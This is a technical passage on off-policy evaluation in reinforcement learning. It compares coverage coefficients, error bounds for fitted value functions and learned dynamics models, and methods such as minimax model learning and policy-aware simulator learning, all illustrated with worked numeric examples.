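With exact weights, the method stayed stable in small problems where ordinary fitted Q-evaluation converged slowly or diverged. The researchers also tested estimated weights on 50 logs of 25,000 transitions from a version of CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error in the value from 6.00 to 5.15 and gave a more accurate estimate on 44 of the 50 logs. The shift was mild, with a typical effective sample size of 76 percent of the log. Most of the error remained after weighting, so amplification was probably not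 its main cause in this task.

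## Coverage measures that take account of the value function

A *coverage coefficient* bounds how much larger a fitted value function's errors can be under the target policy than on the logged data. The crudest is the largest occupancy ratio, which is often much larger than necessary because it allows for every possible pattern of errors, when a fitted value function can make only some of them.

### From the largest ratio to the errors a class can make

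For a candidate value function $f$, let $g_f=f-\mathcal T^\pi f$ be its value-update error. The error in the estimated value is the average of $g_f$ over the target policy's occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. Jiang and Xie bound this average in two steps:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g_f]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g_f^2]}\;\le\;\sqrt{C_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[g_f^2]},\qquad C_{\max}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

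The left inequality holds because the average of a quantity never exceeds its root mean square. The right one holds because no state-action pair is more than $C_{\max}$ times as common under the target policy as in the log.

$C_{\max}$ is the original *concentrability coefficient*. Suppose the class is Bellman complete and contains $|\mathcal F|$ functions, and the analyst chooses the one with the smallest estimated value-update error on the log. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in the value is then at most about

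$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The amount of data required for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to the coefficient. Fitted Q-evaluation has a similar bound, but the log then has to cover the target policy's distribution at every time step separately, not just its average over time.

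If actions in the running example affect only the immediate reward, $C_{\max}$ is 5 for any horizon, while the largest weight of a ten-step trajectory is $5^{10}$, almost ten million. But even 5 is a worst case, which occurs only if all the error falls on action 2. If no function in the class can have such an error, a smaller coefficient is enough:

$$C_{\mathrm{sq}}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g_f^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[g_f^2]},\qquad C_{\mathrm{avg}}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g_f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[g_f^2]}.$$

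$C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in an average, and $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ is never larger than $C_{\max}$. If any pattern of errors is possible, $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ equals the mean squared occupancy ratio, or one plus the chi-square divergence. (Jiang and Xie say the same of $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$, but an error confined to the pair with the largest ratio brings $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ up to $C_{\max}$.)

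### Linear value functions

When value functions are linear in features $\phi(s,a)$ and the class is Bellman complete, the value-update errors are linear too. $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is then at most

$$C_{\mathrm{lin}}=\bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi,\qquad \bar\phi_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi],\quad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\phi^\top].$$

This is the squared length of the target policy's mean feature vector, with more weight on directions in which the log has little data.

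In the running example, suppose each action has its own indicator feature, which is 1 for that action and 0 for the other. The target policy's mean feature vector is then $(0.5, 0.5)$, and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1. The coefficient is $0.25/0.9+0.25/0.1=2.78$, which is one plus the chi-square divergence of 1.78. If the only feature is the constant 1, the mean feature, $\Sigma$ and the coefficient all equal 1.

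| Features | What the class assumes | $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ | $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator per action | Nothing | 5 | 2.78 |
| One feature, equal to 3 for action 1 and 4 for action 2 | Action 2 earns a third more than action 1 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| One constant | Both actions earn the same | 1 | 1 |

The policies and the log are the same in all three rows. The coefficient falls because the analyst assumes more about the value function, and it is meaningful only if the assumption is true. If the success rates are 60 and 80 percent, the constant feature gives an estimate of 0.62, the log's average, but the true value is 0.70. More data will not remove this error. The feature in the middle row matches these success rates, so the low coefficient in that row is justified.

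A linear class can also make up for missing support. Suppose half the logged patients received 8 units of a drug and half received 10, and the mean reward is a straight line in the dose. $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ then equals 1 plus the squared distance of the target policy's mean dose from 9. It is 10 for a policy that always gives 12 units. For a policy that gives 6 units to half the patients and 12 to the rest, it is only 1, although the log contains neither dose and $C_{\max}$ is infinite. An error in the slope causes equal and opposite errors at the two doses, which cancel in the average. Estimates for the individual doses are less reliable, and the relevant coefficient for them is $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$, which is 9 here. The log cannot be used to check whether the dose response is straight, because it contains only two doses and a line fits any two points.

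Some papers instead assume that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is not too close to zero. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the inverse of this eigenvalue is an upper bound on the coefficient for every target policy. With indicator features, the inverse is 1 divided by the rarest state-action pair's share of the log, which gives 10 in the running example. The inverse is then always at least the number of state-action pairs, so the bound is of little use in large problems.

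### What goes wrong without Bellman completeness

$C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ depends on the features that the target policy actually encounters, but a linear method uses its own linear prediction of the next features, which is exact only under Bellman completeness. Without completeness, $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ can be close to 1 even if the estimate is useless.

Least-squares temporal-difference learning solves the equation $A\theta=b$, where

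$$A=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[\phi(s,a)\{\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',\pi)\}^\top\big],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi(s,a)\,r].$$

If $A$ is invertible and the true value function is in the class, the solution is correct with unlimited data. Early analyses therefore used $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ as the coverage coefficient. The smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the minimum length of $Ax$ over all unit vectors $x$, so it is close to zero when $A$ is close to non-invertible.

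$1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is a poor measure of coverage. Doubling every feature quadruples $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ without changing the estimated value, and adding a redundant feature makes $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ zero. Jiang and Xie add that the measure is hard to interpret unless the log comes from the target policy's own long-run distribution. It also does not depend on where the target policy starts. Suppose the log consists of two groups of records with no features in common, and $A$ has 0.001 on its diagonal for the first group and 1 for the second. If the target policy starts in the second group and never leaves it, the first group is irrelevant, but $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is still 1,000.

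Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, use an example of this kind to compare their own coefficient with a bound that follows from the work of Perdomo and colleagues. That bound does not change when the features are rescaled, but it still depends on the worst direction. (In the printed example every record leads to the same next feature, which does not produce the stated matrix. The example works if one group of records ends the process.)

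### Feature-dynamics coverage

Amortila and colleagues replace $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ with

$$C_\phi=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\,\Sigma\,A^{-\top}\phi_0,$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector of the starting states with the target policy's actions. They derive it by treating the problem as an *instrumental-variable* regression. The expected reward is linear in $\phi(s,a)$ minus $\gamma$ times the expected next features, but the log contains only one random next state for each record. Ordinary regression on such noisy inputs is biased. The current features serve as the instrument, because they are related to the true inputs but not to the noise.

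The formula is easier to interpret as a forecast. Let $B$ be the matrix that best predicts the next features from the current ones on the logged data. Starting from $\phi_0$ and applying $B$ repeatedly gives a predicted path, whose discounted average is

$$\mu_\phi=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tB^t\phi_0,\qquad C_\phi=\mu_\phi^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mu_\phi.$$

This has the same form as $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$, with the predicted features in place of the real ones. The sum converges only if every eigenvalue of $\gamma B$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value, but the formula with $A$ applies whenever $A$ is invertible.

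The two-state example from the previous section shows how much the coefficients can differ. State A has feature 1 and leads to state B, which has feature 2 and leads back to itself. The target policy starts in A, and $\gamma=0.99$.

| Share of log from B | $C_{\max}$ | $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ | $C_\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 3.96 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 1.58 | 0.001 |
| 95% | 1.04 | 1.03 | 3.2 |
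| 96.1% | 1.03 | 1.02 | infinite |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

At about 96.1 percent, $A$ is exactly zero and least-squares temporal-difference learning fails. Neither $C_{\max}$ nor $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ indicates this failure. Zanette's multiplier for incompleteness, which is separate from concentrability, also becomes infinite at this point.

The tiny values in the top rows again result from an assumption, in this case that B's value is always twice A's, so the rewards observed in A are enough to determine both. The infinite value does not mean that the log lacks information, because deleting half of the records from B would reduce $C_\phi$ to 0.28. $C_\phi$ therefore measures how well one method can use the log, and a different method may do better with the same data.

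Amortila and colleagues prove two error bounds. With enough data, the error of least-squares temporal-difference learning is at most about

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

plus terms that shrink faster. The number of features does not affect the main term. But "enough data" still depends on $\sigma_{\min}(A)$, and in the example with two groups of records it means more than 30 million records, apart from a constant factor. The other bound replaces $A$ and $\Sigma$ with their estimates from the log and holds at any sample size. In exchange, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $d+\ln(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features and 95 percent confidence, this factor makes the bound 2.8 times as wide. Both bounds leave out a constant, so they are better for comparing logs than for reporting a confidence interval.

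### How the new coefficient relates to older ones

With one indicator feature per state-action pair, the predicted path is the target policy's actual occupancy, and $C_\phi$ is one plus the chi-square divergence. Under Bellman completeness, the linear prediction of the next features is exact, so $C_\phi=C_{\mathrm{lin}}$. $C_\phi$ is at most 1 if the features include a constant, the eigenvalue condition holds, and the logged, next and starting features all have the same mean. Previous results for data close to what the target policy would generate compared whole distributions instead of means.

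In a less familiar special case, an analyst merges states into groups and fits one value per group and action. The fitted values then correspond to a simplified process in which each group's transitions are the average of its members' transitions in the log. *Aggregated concentrability* compares the target policy's occupancy in this simplified process with the log. In this case, $C_\phi$ equals the version of aggregated concentrability based on mean squared ratios.

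For example, suppose an analyst merges two types of patient because their total expected rewards are equal. Type 1 always goes to ward X and type 2 to ward Y. The log consists of separately drawn transitions, with both types equally common, but only 2.5 percent of the ward records come from Y. All the patients in the target population are type 1, so none go to Y, and the mean squared ratio for the ward stage is $1/0.975=1.03$. In the merged process, half the patients go to Y, and the figure is $0.25/0.975+0.25/0.025=10.3$. The larger number is the relevant one for the merged estimate, because that estimate averages over both wards and is therefore affected by the noisy estimate for Y.

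### Coverage from moment-matching weights

Q-MMR, the method of Li and Jiang that learns a weight for each logged data point, leads to the same coefficient by another route. Its error bound for an $H$-step problem is

$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathcal L}_h+V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2(H+1)/\delta)}{n}}\;\sum_{h=0}^{H}\|\hat w_h\|.$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal L}_h$ is the mismatch that remains at step $h$, $\|\hat w_h\|$ is the root mean square of the weights at that step, and $\|\hat w_0\|=1$. The size of the weights serves as the measure of coverage. When several sets of weights match equally well, Li and Jiang choose the one with the smallest mean square.

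For linear classes and large samples, the mean squared weight at each step equals the finite-horizon version of $C_\phi$. Amortila and colleagues find the same relation in discounted problems, where $C_\phi$ is the mean square of the weights that minimax weight learning estimates when both of its classes are linear. Under Bellman completeness, the weights are the closest approximation to the true occupancy ratio in the span of the class. A class with only a constant feature gives every record in the running example a weight of 1 instead of 0.556 or 5.

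Q-MMR extends the idea to nonlinear classes. Its bound has no penalty for the size of the class because the weights at each step depend only on earlier data and the current states and actions, so they are independent of the noise in the rewards and next states. In a discounted problem with pooled transitions, the weights also depend on the next states, so they are no longer independent of this noise. The result therefore requires a finite horizon and independent trajectories, and it does not cover logs from a policy that adapted to earlier outcomes.

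The bound has explicit constants, so an analyst can compute it. Suppose the data are 100,000 ten-step episodes from the running example, where actions affect only immediate rewards and each success earns 0.1. With indicator features, the mismatch is zero and the root mean square weight is about 1.67 at each step, so the 95 percent confidence bound is 0.19. This bound is valid but very loose, because the best possible standard deviation is about 0.0007. It allows for noise as large as the whole range of total rewards at every step.

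With a constant feature, the bound is 0.12, and it falls to 0.012 with ten million episodes. But the estimate stays near 0.62 when the true value is 0.70, so the error of about 0.08 exceeds the smaller bound. The bound assumes realizability, and neither the mismatch nor the size of the weights shows that this assumption is false.

Li and Jiang distinguish two reasons for large weights. The log may have too little data in some direction, which makes $\Sigma$ nearly singular, or the repeated predictions may grow from step to step even though the data cover every direction well. The two-state example at 96.1 percent is a discounted case of this growth. Bellman completeness rules out the growth, so under completeness large weights indicate too little data in some direction.

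### Evaluating one policy and searching over many

All the coefficients so far concern a single target policy fixed in advance. A search over many policies tends to pick poorly estimated ones, so it also needs a way to correct for this. Suppose a log contains 10,000 patients who received a standard drug, which works 70 percent of the time, and 20 patients for each of 50 rare drugs, which work half the time. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one rare drug worked in 15 or more of its 20 patients and so looks better than the standard drug.

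*All-policy coverage* avoids this by requiring a small coefficient for every policy in the search. In the version used in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the log must cover every state distribution that a policy can produce. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the condition "simple but fairly strong". In some environments no log can satisfy it. For example, if every sequence of actions leads to its own state, two actions and ten steps give 1,024 possible paths, and for any log some policy has a $C_{\max}$ of at least 1,024. In a linear MDP with two actions and 20 features, by contrast, Jiang and Xie's result guarantees that some logged distribution keeps the coefficient at 40 or less for all policies.

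*Single-policy coverage* is enough if the search is *pessimistic*, which means it ranks policies by a lower confidence limit instead of the estimate. In the drug example, the usual 95 percent limit is 0.27 below the success rate for a drug with 20 patients and 0.01 below it for the standard drug. The search would choose a rare drug only if it worked in all 20 patients. In general, a pessimistic search finds a policy nearly as good as any policy that the log covers well, even if the log does not cover the best policy.

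Because $C_{\max}$ is unknown over many steps, the limits cannot use it. The method that Jiang and Xie describe instead keeps every value function that is consistent with the log and scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. This lower limit is valid, but the chosen policy's true value may be far above it. An accurate estimate still requires the log to cover the chosen policy.

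According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two combinations of realizability and coverage are each sufficient for finding a good policy under Bellman completeness. Either the class contains every policy's value function and the log covers one good policy, or the class contains one value function and the log covers all policies. The log can therefore cover fewer policies if the analyst makes stronger assumptions about the class.

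### What an analyst can compute

In a one-step problem with a known target policy, the analyst can calculate or directly estimate all of these coefficients. In a multi-step problem, most of them depend on the unknown dynamics.

| Quantity | Available from a multi-step log? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ | Yes | The logged features |
| $C_{\max}$ | Not directly | The target policy's occupancy |
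| $C_{\mathrm{sq}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ | Not directly | The target policy's occupancy and the value-update errors |
| $C_{\mathrm{lin}}$ | Only partly | $\Sigma$, which the log provides, and the target's mean features, which depend on the dynamics |
| $C_\phi$ | Yes, as an estimate | Logged transitions and the starting features |
| Q-MMR's mismatch and weights | Yes | Logged trajectories and the chosen class |

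Even the value-update error on the logged data is hard to estimate. The average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ includes the variance of $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ as well as the value-update error. This variance differs between candidate functions, so the function with the smallest average may not have the smallest value-update error. Two independent next states for each record would solve the problem, but a log normally has only one. The usual correction estimates the variance with an extra regression and subtracts it, which requires the regression's function class to contain each candidate's value update. If the regression uses the candidate class itself, this requirement is Bellman completeness.

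## Errors in a learned dynamics model

A learned dynamics model is easier to check than a fitted value function, because the log contains an observed next state to compare with each one-step prediction. An analyst fits next-state probabilities $\hat P$, and rewards if they are unknown, to the log, then runs the target policy in the model many times from typical starting states and averages the discounted rewards. With enough runs, simulation noise becomes negligible, and if the environment has not changed since logging, the remaining error comes from the model. That error can be large even when the one-step predictions fit the log well, because small mistakes accumulate over a long simulation and the target policy may reach states and actions for which the log has little data.

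### From one-step errors to an error in value

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration, converts one-step errors into a limit on the error in value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the model's expected reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total (the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation). Let $V$ and $\hat V$ be the target policy's value functions in the environment and in the model. Each equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

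$$V-\hat V=(R-\hat R)+\gamma(P-\hat P)\hat V+\gamma P(V-\hat V).$$

The first term is at most $\epsilon_R$. In the second, the model sends at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to the wrong states, and no two states differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The third is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$. Solving for that gap gives the classic bound:

$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

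With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon_T=0.02$ and exact rewards, the bound is 99. Values lie between 0 and 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a model that misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute much of this looseness to double counting. The classic argument counts another 1 percent of the total probability as misplaced at every step, including probability already counted, so its bound reaches 200 percent by step 200. Lobel and Parr instead track the *overlap* between the real and simulated state distributions, which is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities. At least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap remains after each step, so the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. In the example, at most 63 percent of the probability is misplaced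 after 100 steps and at most 87 percent after 200.

Expected rewards at step $t$ can differ by at most 1 on the misplaced part and $\epsilon_R$ on the overlap. Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R+\gamma q}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma q)},$$

where $q=\epsilon_T/2$ is the probability misplaced per step. For the same model, this bound is 49.75. The two bounds nearly agree for very accurate models and separate as the error grows:

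| L1 transition error | Probability misplaced per step | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

No better bound is possible from the same information. Lobel and Parr describe an environment with two states, the first with reward 1 and the second with reward 0, where the agent always stays in the state it starts in. The model's only error is that it moves from the first state to the second with probability 0.01 per step. The true value of the first state is 100, but the model's estimate is 50.25. Even under the tight bound, to guarantee an error of at most 5, the model can misplace at most about 0.05 percent of the probability per step.

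Typical errors are much smaller than these worst cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimated the transitions of a small engine-replacement problem from simulated data. With 25 samples per state-action pair, the average error in the optimal value was 0.50 and the classic bound averaged 14.0. With 5,000 samples, they fell to 0.036 and 1.02. In all 200 repetitions, the optimal policy in the estimated model was also optimal in the true problem, so these are also errors in evaluating a fixed policy. The bound was about 28 times the average error at both sample sizes, so the two shrank at the same rate.

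### Where policy shift enters

Both bounds require a limit on the model's error in every state, which a log cannot supply for states it does not contain. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a version that averages the error instead. If the rewards are known, the error in the estimated value $\hat J$ is exactly

$$\hat J-J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[\hat V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\hat V(s')\big]\Big].$$

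The average is over the states and actions that the target policy visits in the real environment, but training and validation measure the model's error on the logged distribution $d^D$.

Suppose that in the running example both policies visit the same states, and the model is exact for action 1 but has an L1 error of 0.01 for action 2. The model's average error is 0.001 on the log and 0.005 under the target policy. With $\gamma=0.99$, the averaged lemma gives a limit of 4.95 if the log average is used, but the correct limit, which uses the target-policy average, is 24.75. The two limits differ by a factor of five, which is the largest occupancy ratio, $C_{\max}$. In general, multiplying the model's average error on the log by $C_{\max}$ gives a valid limit on its average error under the target policy.

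An analyst who does not know the occupancy ratio can use a bound with separate terms for the model and the policies. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it "simulation lemma II":

$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest absolute reward, $\epsilon_m$ is the average KL divergence between true and predicted next states on the logged data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest KL(target, behaviour) in any state. The proof replaces the target policy with the behaviour policy in the real environment, switches from the environment to the model, and then switches back to the target policy. The policy term has a factor of two because the policy changes twice. The square roots come from Pinsker's inequality.

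This bound is useful only for policies that are almost identical. In the running example, $\epsilon_\pi$ is 0.511, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=1$ the second term is about 20,000, although values cannot exceed 100. The term falls below 100 only if $\epsilon_\pi$ is below 0.0000125. It also stays the same when the model is perfect and the true error is zero, because the proof never uses the model's accuracy under the target policy. A bound that multiplies the model error by a coverage coefficient shrinks to zero as the model improves.

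Luo and colleagues call the growth of the error bound quadratic in the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Jiang calls it linear because one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the range of possible values, and the bound as a share of that range grows in proportion to the effective horizon. Jiang regards linear growth as the best one can generally hope for from one-step data. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) has a similar bound, in which the squared effective horizon multiplies the sum of an estimation error and a distribution-shift term.

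Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, obtain only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the model-error term by training the model adversarially. They train a second network to distinguish the model's simulated data from logged data, and train the model to make the two indistinguishable. The error in this bound is a distance between whole occupancies, so it can already include drift accumulated over many steps. Having only one factor is therefore an improvement only if training makes that distance small.

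In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained models on one policy's data and measured their errors on the states that later policies visited. The error rose with the KL divergence between the policies, but more slowly when the model had more training data. A worst-case bound does not account for how well the model generalizes to these new states. Under the paper's own worst-case bound, the best simulation length is zero steps, but a version that uses the measured growth in error can justify short simulations starting from logged states.

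### Balancing matched and unmatched histories

Besides bounding the effect of policy shift, an analyst can train the model to reduce it. Liu and colleagues do this for deterministic target policies and a fixed horizon $H$. They compare patients whose treatment has matched the target policy through step $t$ with patients who first depart from it at that step. The log records how the target treatment worked only for the first group, but the model has to predict its effect for both.

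Their bound, in simplified notation, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[(\hat V-V)^2\big]\le2H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_t\mid\text{matched up to }t\big]+B_t\,\mathrm{IPM}\big(p_t^{\text{match}},p_t^{\text{depart}}\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is the model's squared error in the reward plus its squared error in the expected next value. The integral probability metric (IPM) measures how much the distributions of the two groups' states differ in the learned representation. If they are similar, a model that is accurate on the matched patients is also accurate on the others. The constant $B_t$ depends on how large and irregular the loss can be. The left side averages squared errors over individual starting states, so overestimates for some patients cannot cancel underestimates for others.

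The training objective has four parts:

1. the prediction loss on the whole log;
2. the prediction loss on matched histories, divided by the share of trajectories that have matched so far;
3. the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups at each step, multiplied by a tuning constant because $B_t$ is unknown;
4. a penalty on the model's complexity.

The second part gives the same weight to all histories that match up to a given step, so the method does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities. Importance sampling would weight each history by the inverse of its probability under the behaviour policy, and those weights vary more.

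Liu and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary one, with a version trained without the first part, and with importance sampling. The table gives the root mean squared error in the average value.

| Task | Balanced model | Ordinary model | Without whole-log loss | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, about 190 steps | 0.41 | 0.75 | 41.8 | 194.5 |
| Cart Pole, about 23 steps | 0.078 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 2.86 |
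| Mountain Car, about 150 steps | 12.3 | 17.2 | 72.6 | 149.7 |
| HIV simulator (relative error) | 0.062 | 0.067 | not reported | 0.95 |

The HIV simulator represents a patient with six numbers and has four possible treatments. Each log contained only 50 trajectories, and the results are averages over 80 runs. Per-step importance sampling had a relative error of 0.273 and its weighted form had 0.146, both much lower than the error of basic importance sampling. The ordinary model's error was already 0.067, so most of the improvement over these methods came from using a model at all.

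In the control tasks, the behaviour policy replaced the target policy's action with a random one 20 percent of the time. Cart Pole has only two actions, so some random choices would match the target policy's action anyway. If half of them did, about 9 percent of 23-step histories would match throughout, but only two in a billion 190-step histories would. This explains why training mainly on matched histories fails in the long version. Liu and colleagues also report that the balancing penalty had less effect than the reweighting in the second part.

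### Why maximum likelihood can choose the wrong model

Most dynamics models are trained to maximize the *likelihood* of the logged data, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the observed next states. With enough data, this finds the true model if the model class contains it. Otherwise it finds the model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true dynamics on the logged data, and that model may be a poor choice for evaluation.

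Suppose a treatment cures 90 percent of patients in one step, and each record also includes one pixel of a television showing static, which is black or white with equal probability. The model class contains two candidates. Model A predicts the correct cure rate but gives the pixel a 90 percent chance of being black. Model B predicts the correct pixel probabilities but a cure rate of 50 percent. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the model is 0.511 for A and 0.368 for B, so maximum likelihood chooses B. The treatment's estimated value is then 0.5 instead of 0.9, and more data makes this error more likely.

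Policy shift causes a different mistake, in which maximum likelihood can select the model that is less accurate for the target policy. Suppose both actions in the running example cure half the patients. One model wrongly predicts 60 percent for action 1 but is right about action 2. Another wrongly predicts 70 percent for action 2 but is right about action 1. The average divergence on the log is 0.018 for the first model and 0.009 for the second, whose larger error counts for less because action 2 is rare in the log. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the second model, even though its error for the target policy is 0.10 and the first model's is 0.05.

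Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, address both problems by building the exact error formula into the training loss:

$$\mathcal L(w,V,\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Big[w(s,a)\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\big[V(x)\big]-V(s')\Big\}\Big].$$

If $w$ is the true occupancy ratio and $V$ is the target policy's value function in the model, this loss times $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the error in the estimated value. Neither function is known in advance, and $V$ depends on the model that training selects. The method therefore selects the model that minimizes the largest absolute loss over a class of possible weights and a class of possible value functions. The true model has zero loss for every $w$ and $V$.

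With unlimited data, the error in value is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest achievable worst-case loss. This bound holds if, for every candidate model, the function classes contain either the true occupancy ratio and the model's value function, or the model's occupancy ratio and the true value function. An analyst can calculate each candidate model's value function without data from the environment, and so can check whether the classes contain it, but cannot check whether they contain the true occupancy ratio or the true value function.

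The choice of value functions determines whether the method ignores irrelevant noise. In the television example, if the only value function is "1 if cured, 0 otherwise", model A has a loss of 0 and model B a loss of 0.4, so the method chooses A. If the class also includes "1 if the pixel is black, 0 otherwise", model A's worst loss rises to 0.4 and the two models tie. A class large enough to be safe can therefore remove the method's advantage over maximum likelihood. The two methods give identical estimates when the model has a separate parameter for every transition and the class is large enough to reveal an error in any of them.

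Voloshin and colleagues compared minimax model learning with maximum likelihood on a one-dimensional linear system with random noise, using only models without noise. When the model class was small, both methods chose the true coefficients. With a richer class, minimax learning chose different coefficients that partly made up for the missing noise, and its value estimates were more accurate. They point out that a policy optimized in this model would perform worse in the real system. On a modified Cart Pole task, minimax learning's error was nearly ten times smaller than maximum likelihood's. The gap was even larger with an earlier value-aware method, which accounts for the value function but not for policy shift.

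### Training a simulator for many policies

A minimax model chosen for one target policy may be wrong for the next. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, by Christoph Dann, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri, instead seeks a model that is accurate for every policy in a class:

$$\min_{\hat P}\max_{\pi}\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big|.$$

Searching over all policies is expensive, so the practical version trains a critic to find differences between real and simulated next states. For smooth critics, this measures the Wasserstein distance. If the value function changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, the largest error over all policies is at most

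$$\frac{\gamma L_v\,\kappa}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[W_1(P,\hat P)\big],$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest occupancy ratio for any policy in the class. In the running example with the same states under every policy, $\kappa$ is 5 for the target policy but 10 if the class includes a policy that always takes action 2. Without coverage, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound is empty.

Dann and colleagues propose to reduce model error by collecting more data. They define an *Error-MDP*, which has the real environment's transitions but uses the model's one-step error as its reward. A policy that earns a high reward there visits states and actions where the model predicts poorly, and its transitions become new training data. Their theorem shows only that the Error-MDP's optimal value, times a constant, is an upper bound on the largest value error. They call this a duality between the error-seeking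 policy and the worst-case policy, the one whose value the model gets most wrong, but the two can differ because some prediction errors have no effect on value.

In five simulated control environments, the initial data contained few transitions from sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or joints at their limits. The new method reduced prediction error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with maximum likelihood. On the pendulum, the error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The maximum-likelihood model was trained only on the biased initial data, whereas the new method also collected transitions where its error was high, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the objective and how much from the extra data.

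In a second experiment, Dann and colleagues let both methods learn simulators from a million steps in the real environment, then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best real performance in all four tasks, while those trained in the maximum-likelihood simulators failed in three. The two methods again collected different data. With a fixed log, one could use the critic's loss but not the active sampling, which seems to be an important part of the method.

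### When a small one-step error is enough

Many practical models predict a single next state and minimize the squared distance to the observed one. Jiang points out that a small squared error does not imply the small total variation that the simulation lemma requires. Suppose the next state is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is 5, a state that never occurs. If states 0 and 10 have value 0 and state 5 has value 1, the predicted value is wrong by 1 at every such step. Jiang suggests that this mismatch, rather than an unusually fast accumulation of error, may explain why learned models have a reputation for drifting.

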